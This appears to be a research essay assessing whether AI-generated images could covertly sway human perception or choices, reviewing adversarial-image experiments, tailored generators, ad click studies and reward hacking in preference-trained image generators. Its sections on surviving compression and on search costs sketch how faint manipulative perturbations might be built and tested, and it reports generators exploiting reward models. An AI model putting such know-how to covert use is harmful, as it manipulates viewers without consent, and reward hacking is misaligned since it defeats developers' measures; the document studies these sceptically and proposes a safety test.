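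In a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of both papers, describes losing two hours to Twitter, which only rearranges existing posts. Sohl-Dickstein expects to be defenceless against a system that generates video, sound and text for one person from that person's online history. On this view, adversarial examples are an early warning that very precise control of a neural system is possible.

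During the talk, Sohl-Dickstein showed two altered versions of a picture and asked the audience which looked more like a cat. Sohl-Dickstein estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the version altered towards "cat", a split of roughly 60 to 40. A show of hands is a poor measurement because people can see how others vote, and the published figure for changes of that size is 52%. That small effect is the main weakness of the argument, since a computed change can make a classifier give almost any answer the attacker wants but has only slightly shifted people's choices.

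Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that a better understanding of vision has already led to illusions that nobody could have produced fifty years ago, except by an unlikely accident. One example is the Scintillating Starburst of 2021, which builds on research since the 1970s into brightness and illusory contours. Another is a set of "chimerical" colours, which no physical surface can have. A model of colour vision predicted that people could experience these colours and showed how to produce them.

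Some examples of hidden perceptual effects depend on timing. In ongoing experiments, an image can become practically invisible if it is flashed at a low point in a rhythm of brain activity, and people can reset that rhythm by choosing to press a button.

These cases make it plausible that a person or program with a better model of vision could find more illusions. They are weaker evidence that images could influence people without their noticing. The starburst and the impossible colours are striking because people see them, and changing how something looks is very different from changing what a person buys or believes.

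### Objections and replies

*Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that the visual system learns from ordinary scenes and summarises unusual ones wrongly, much as a neural network does. In the discussion below the essay, its author gives reasons to doubt that adversarial images would work well on people, although the comparison with neural networks might seem to suggest that they would. People can move around a picture, and most adversarial images stop working after most changes in viewpoint. Viewers also differ, and even illusions that seem universal don't work on some people.

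A commenter replied that such changes defeat the average adversarial image but perhaps not the best one. The untimed Google experiments give this some support, since changes of 2 levels to the images still biased the choices of people who took part online and could move their eyes freely. Veerabadran and colleagues also found images that swayed several separate groups of participants, though by different amounts. A small effect can clearly survive differences between screens and people, but it is much less certain that a large one would.

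The same commenter raised a harder problem with equating illusions and adversarial examples. An attacker can push a network towards an arbitrary wrong answer, whereas known illusions produce a short list of familiar mistakes about length, colour, motion and the like. If people have the same weakness as networks, it is odd that nobody has found an illusion that makes a banana look like a crocodile. The reply is that nobody can search a brain the way an attacker searches a network, which is true but explains only why evidence of such illusions is missing.

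Other sceptics argue that most of an image's influence depends on what people recognise in it. A photograph of a spider frightens people because they see a spider. The fact that it looks like a spider contains far less information than the pixels do, so most changes an attacker could make to the pixels would never affect behaviour. To frighten people, the picture would have to look frightening, and they would notice that it did.

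There are exceptions. Flashes can cause seizures and coloured stripes can cause aftereffects, whatever the picture shows. Single sites in a monkey's visual cortex also respond to changes that people can barely detect. But none of these effects has steered a person towards a decision chosen in advance.

Adversarial images that work under more conditions often look more meaningful to people, and both sides cite this. Elsayed and colleagues describe a picture of a cat altered so that a network classified it as a computer even after it was rotated or resized. Parts of the altered picture look like a computer to people too. A patch designed to make networks detect a toaster from several viewpoints also looks rather like a toaster. Elsayed and colleagues took this as a clue that such images might affect people. A sceptic can take it as a sign that any image that works on people does so through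 ordinary resemblance rather than a hidden effect on the brain.

These readings are compatible, because a resemblance can be real but too faint for people to report. Participants in the Google experiments, for example, felt that they were choosing at random. It is still unknown how much an image can influence people before the resemblance becomes obvious.

### Predicting how a viewer will react

A deliberate attack needs either a model that predicts the viewer's reaction or feedback from real viewers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, fitted models to individual people. They generated handwritten digits with a diffusion model and corrected the picture after every denoising step:

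xₜ₋₁ = denoise(xₜ) − γ · ∇ℓ( f(xₜ), y )

Here f is a network that classifies the digit, y is the answer the researchers want, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The loss ℓ falls as the network's answer approaches y. To make two people disagree, the researchers add two losses together. One pushes the first person's model towards "3", for example, and the other pushes the second person's towards "7".

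Wei and colleagues began with 116,715 answers from 246 people to nearly 20,000 ambiguous digits. Training the networks on these answers raised their accuracy in predicting people's choices by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person.

The researchers then recruited 18 people and fitted a model to each person's answers to 500 questions. In the next round, pairs of participants saw about 180 digits generated to make them disagree. The pairs split between the two intended answers about 3 percentage points more often than with the earlier digits. When they did split, each person gave the answer intended for them about 12 points more often. By chance, a split would match the intended direction about half the time.

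A generator can therefore be tailored to particular people, at least slightly. But the digits were visibly ambiguous, and the images affected only which digit a person saw. Wei and colleagues say that emotion, attention and memory would be harder to study this way because one person can complete only a limited number of trials. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions* (2025) has since applied the approach to faces, which are closer to the targets that worry people.

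Without personal data, the attacker has to rely on a general model of human perception. Current models are mediocre at predicting how people see images, at least the deliberately difficult ones used by Reznik and colleagues. People also disagreed about those images often enough that even a perfect model of the average viewer would sometimes be wrong about a particular person.

Shops and social networks have far more data, but their predictions can also be weak. *One Size, Many Fits* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three weeks of records from 40 million users of a large online shop to predict who would click on which advertisement. Given one view that led to a click and one that did not, the model scored the clicked one higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Evidently, most of what makes a person click is either absent from the image or missing from the data.

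### A target other than "cat"

To influence an election or a purchase, an image has to change a more relevant judgment than which animal people see in it. Researchers have models that predict how trustworthy a face looks and have used them to alter faces, but the changes are plainly visible. *PVP* (2025) provides about 120,000 annotations of persuasive images, along with information about viewers, for predicting how persuasive an image will be and generating persuasive images for particular viewers. People rated images from the generator DALL-E as slightly more persuasive than ones found through Google. These images are more like posters than adversarial examples.

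Nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines the two lines of work, although every part of it exists. A researcher could compute a faint change that raises a network's prediction of trustworthiness, then add it to one copy of a photograph of a face and add its mirror image to another copy. People would then say which face looked more trustworthy. Even if they tended to choose the first, the result would not show that anyone would vote differently.

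Evidence is lacking partly because some researchers have chosen not to look for it. Cherep and colleagues say they kept to changes people can interpret and avoided imperceptible ones partly to reduce misuse. They also warn that if people or AI systems have exploitable visual sensitivities, competition may uncover them without anyone looking for them.

### Surviving compression without becoming visible

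Websites usually compress pictures, and compression removes some perturbations more than others. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, describes each 8-by-8-pixel block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. If an attacker changes the brightness of every pixel by up to 2 levels, the strength of any one pattern can change by at most 2 × √64, or 16.

At a quality setting of 50 out of 100, the standard method rounds most of the coarsest patterns in a block to multiples of between 10 and 16, and many of the finest to multiples of around 100. A faint coarse pattern often survives, but a faint fine one usually vanishes because most photographs have little fine detail for it to add to. Higher quality settings remove less. The attacker can allow for compression by including it in the calculation, as the Google researchers did with random rotation and shrinking.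 Some adversarial images still fool a network after someone photographs them.

Strong effects are harder to hide. Pixel changes of 2 levels are difficult to see but barely affect people's choices, while the much stronger perturbations from robust networks add visible parts of another animal. No published image produces an effect that strong with changes that difficult to see.

A generator gives an attacker one advantage over someone who alters photographs. There is no original to stay close to, so the attacker does not have to stay within a perturbation budget. The attacker can choose any light, posture, background and expression, as long as the picture looks ordinary. But this mostly allows familiar effects, such as a smile or warm light, which an attentive viewer can see.

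### What a two-point shift is worth

Suppose a million people with no preference are choosing between two options. Without any influence, about 500,000 choose each. If an image raises the probability of choosing one option from 50% to 52%, about 20,000 more people choose it.

In most real choices, people already have a preference, which makes them harder to influence. A common way to model this is to multiply everyone's odds of choosing the option by the same factor. Going from 50% to 52% multiplies the odds by 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083.

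| Chance of choosing the option before | Chance after | Extra choices per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 20,000 |
| 80% | 81.25% | 12,500 |
| 95% | 95.37% | 3,700 |
| 99% | 99.08% | 760 |

The model and the idea that the shift would carry over at all are both assumptions. Participants in the Google experiments compared nearly identical pictures, whereas someone comparing two politicians has far more information. Still, even the lower rows could matter in a close contest if the effect were real and the other side weren't also using it.

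### What it costs to find one

To find such an image by testing, someone has to be able to tell 52% from 50%. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of independent judgments needed is

n = ( (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02 )²

which is where the earlier figure of about 4,900 comes from. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Because the judgments have to be independent, this means about 4,900 people. One of the Google experiments had 389.

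Testing a single image is affordable because each person can judge many images in one session. At six seconds each, 4,900 judgments take about eight hours and cost roughly $65 to $120 at the $8 to $15 an hour that Veerabadran and colleagues paid. Testing a thousand candidates to find one that works would cost roughly $65,000 to $120,000. If none of them had any effect, about 25 would still appear to work in the desired direction by chance. A laboratory would have to recruit thousands of people to test the candidates and then more to check the apparent successes.

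A large platform already has enough users to run such tests. The 40 million users in Lu and colleagues' data are about 8,000 times as many as one test needs. *Creative4U* (2025) describes month-long live tests of methods for choosing advertising images on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, although it tested generated text rather than images.

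Clicks are a less efficient measure than forced choices, because most people who see an advertisement do not click. Lu and colleagues report an improvement in the click rate from 1.46% to 1.54%. Detecting that difference with the same reliability would take about 360,000 views of each version. A company with tens of millions of users could still run such a test, but it could not test every small variation of every picture.

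### Generators trained on people's votes

The accidental form of the speculation is easier to check, because developers already train generators on human preferences and publish what goes wrong. They usually collect votes between pairs of images and train a reward model, a network that gives each image a score r. The scores have to predict the votes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Developers then adjust the generator to produce images with higher scores. If images with a faint pattern won 52% of votes against otherwise equal images, a perfect reward model would score them about 0.08 higher. Training would then favor adding the pattern, whether or not any voter had noticed it.

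Some training methods could magnify such a small advantage. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) explains that a common method generates several images for one prompt and rescales their scores by how much those scores vary. If four images score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, rescaling makes the gaps as large as if the scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Training then adjusts the generator based on differences that may be meaningless.

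The largest recent example is *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which used about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the output of two unnamed models. Training a generator on the votes alone kept raising the predicted preference, but image quality soon stopped improving and then fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the generator gets a higher score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

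Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures from a version that also had rewards for following the prompt. The generator repeatedly added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as strings of letters on a napkin, and turned illustrations into photorealistic scenes. The researchers then added detectors that cancel any reward for preference when they detect either fault.

Other teams report equally visible problems. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that began to insert people into scenes that did not call for them and drifted towards an anime style. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found distorted objects and duplicated limbs with every reward they tried, and in one case a human body merged with a bear's head. They also tested existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, each containing a flawed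 picture and a sound one. A widely used model called HPS scored the sound picture higher in only 53% of pairs, and another model did so in 42%.

In these cases the generator was exploiting the reward model, since people could see the extra limbs and did not like them. The images also drifted in different directions depending on the reward model. *Pref-GRPO* reports that training on a version of HPS made images severely oversaturated, while training on a different reward model made them unnaturally dark. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that a third reward model, PickScore, gives higher scores to dim light and muted colours. If the generators had found a weakness that human viewers share, the images should have drifted in similar directions.

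Researchers find these faults by looking at the images, however, so they will find only faults that people can see. Ban and colleagues looked at failures, and a picture that exploited its viewers would probably not be among them, because it would tend to win its comparisons.

People's votes also can't show whether a generator produces hidden perceptual effects. In live comparisons, voters gave Ban and colleagues' best version of one generator a rating 69 points above the original's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of the time. Presumably its pictures were better, but images that won through a quirk of vision would raise the rating in the same way. An effect that produced only a 52% win rate would raise the rating by about 14 points, roughly its margin of error.

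Ban and colleagues also took a step that may make hidden patterns less likely. While training the reward model, they randomly changed the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise to the pixels so that the model would not depend on superficial image statistics. The model should give little reward to a faint pattern that the noise drowns out, though it could still reward a coarser one.

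### Generators trained on clicks

Unlike ratings, which record what people say they like, clicks and time spent record what holds their attention, which may be closer to the kind of exploitation that Sohl-Dickstein fears.

*CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that trains a reward model on users' clicks and then uses it to improve the backgrounds of product pictures. Lu and colleagues extended the idea by dividing the users who had viewed each product into as many as five groups and making a different picture for each. They tested several systems on 10,000 products for a week:

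| System | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Before training on clicks | 1.46% |
| Trained on clicks, without information about groups | 1.48% |
| The 2025 system, the same pictures for everyone | 1.51% |
| Trained on clicks, with a picture for each group | 1.54% |

Tailoring pictures to groups gets more clicks, though less than one extra click per thousand views. The differences between the pictures are easy to see. One cosmetics advertisement used bright colours for one group, a minimalist palette for another and a photographic style for a third.

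This system's design also makes a hidden pattern unlikely. The part that learns from clicks writes a text prompt, and a separate image generator turns the prompt into a picture. The system can learn to add a beach or softer light to the prompt, but it has no direct way to learn an arrangement of faint pixel changes. A system that used clicks to adjust the image generator itself would not have this limitation.

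Companies also use generated pictures to keep people talking to chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that adding image generation raised a measure of how widely people used one such product by 1.7% over a text-only version in a seven-day test. The next version, in which the chatbot also sent pictures without being asked, gained another 2.1%, partly because of other improvements. These gains show that people respond to getting pictures, but they are not evidence that anything in the pictures exploited people's vision.

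### Looking for effects that nobody can see

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that manipulation by AI systems can be hard to detect in practice and therefore hard to prevent. Much of the evidence it describes comes from people interacting with AI systems, and these interactions can measurably change their beliefs. No developer or outside evaluator seems to have published a test for hidden perceptual effects in generated images, although companies may have described such tests in internal or little-known safety documents.

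Evaluators could run a basic test without much difficulty by showing people pairs of pictures, one generated before preference training and one after, and asking them to choose between them. They would then repeat the test with new people after adding a little noise to both pictures, or compressing them, to remove any faint pattern while keeping the subject, colours and composition the same. The share of people choosing the newer picture should fall towards 50% if the preference depended on a faint pattern, but hardly change if people simply liked the newer pictures better.
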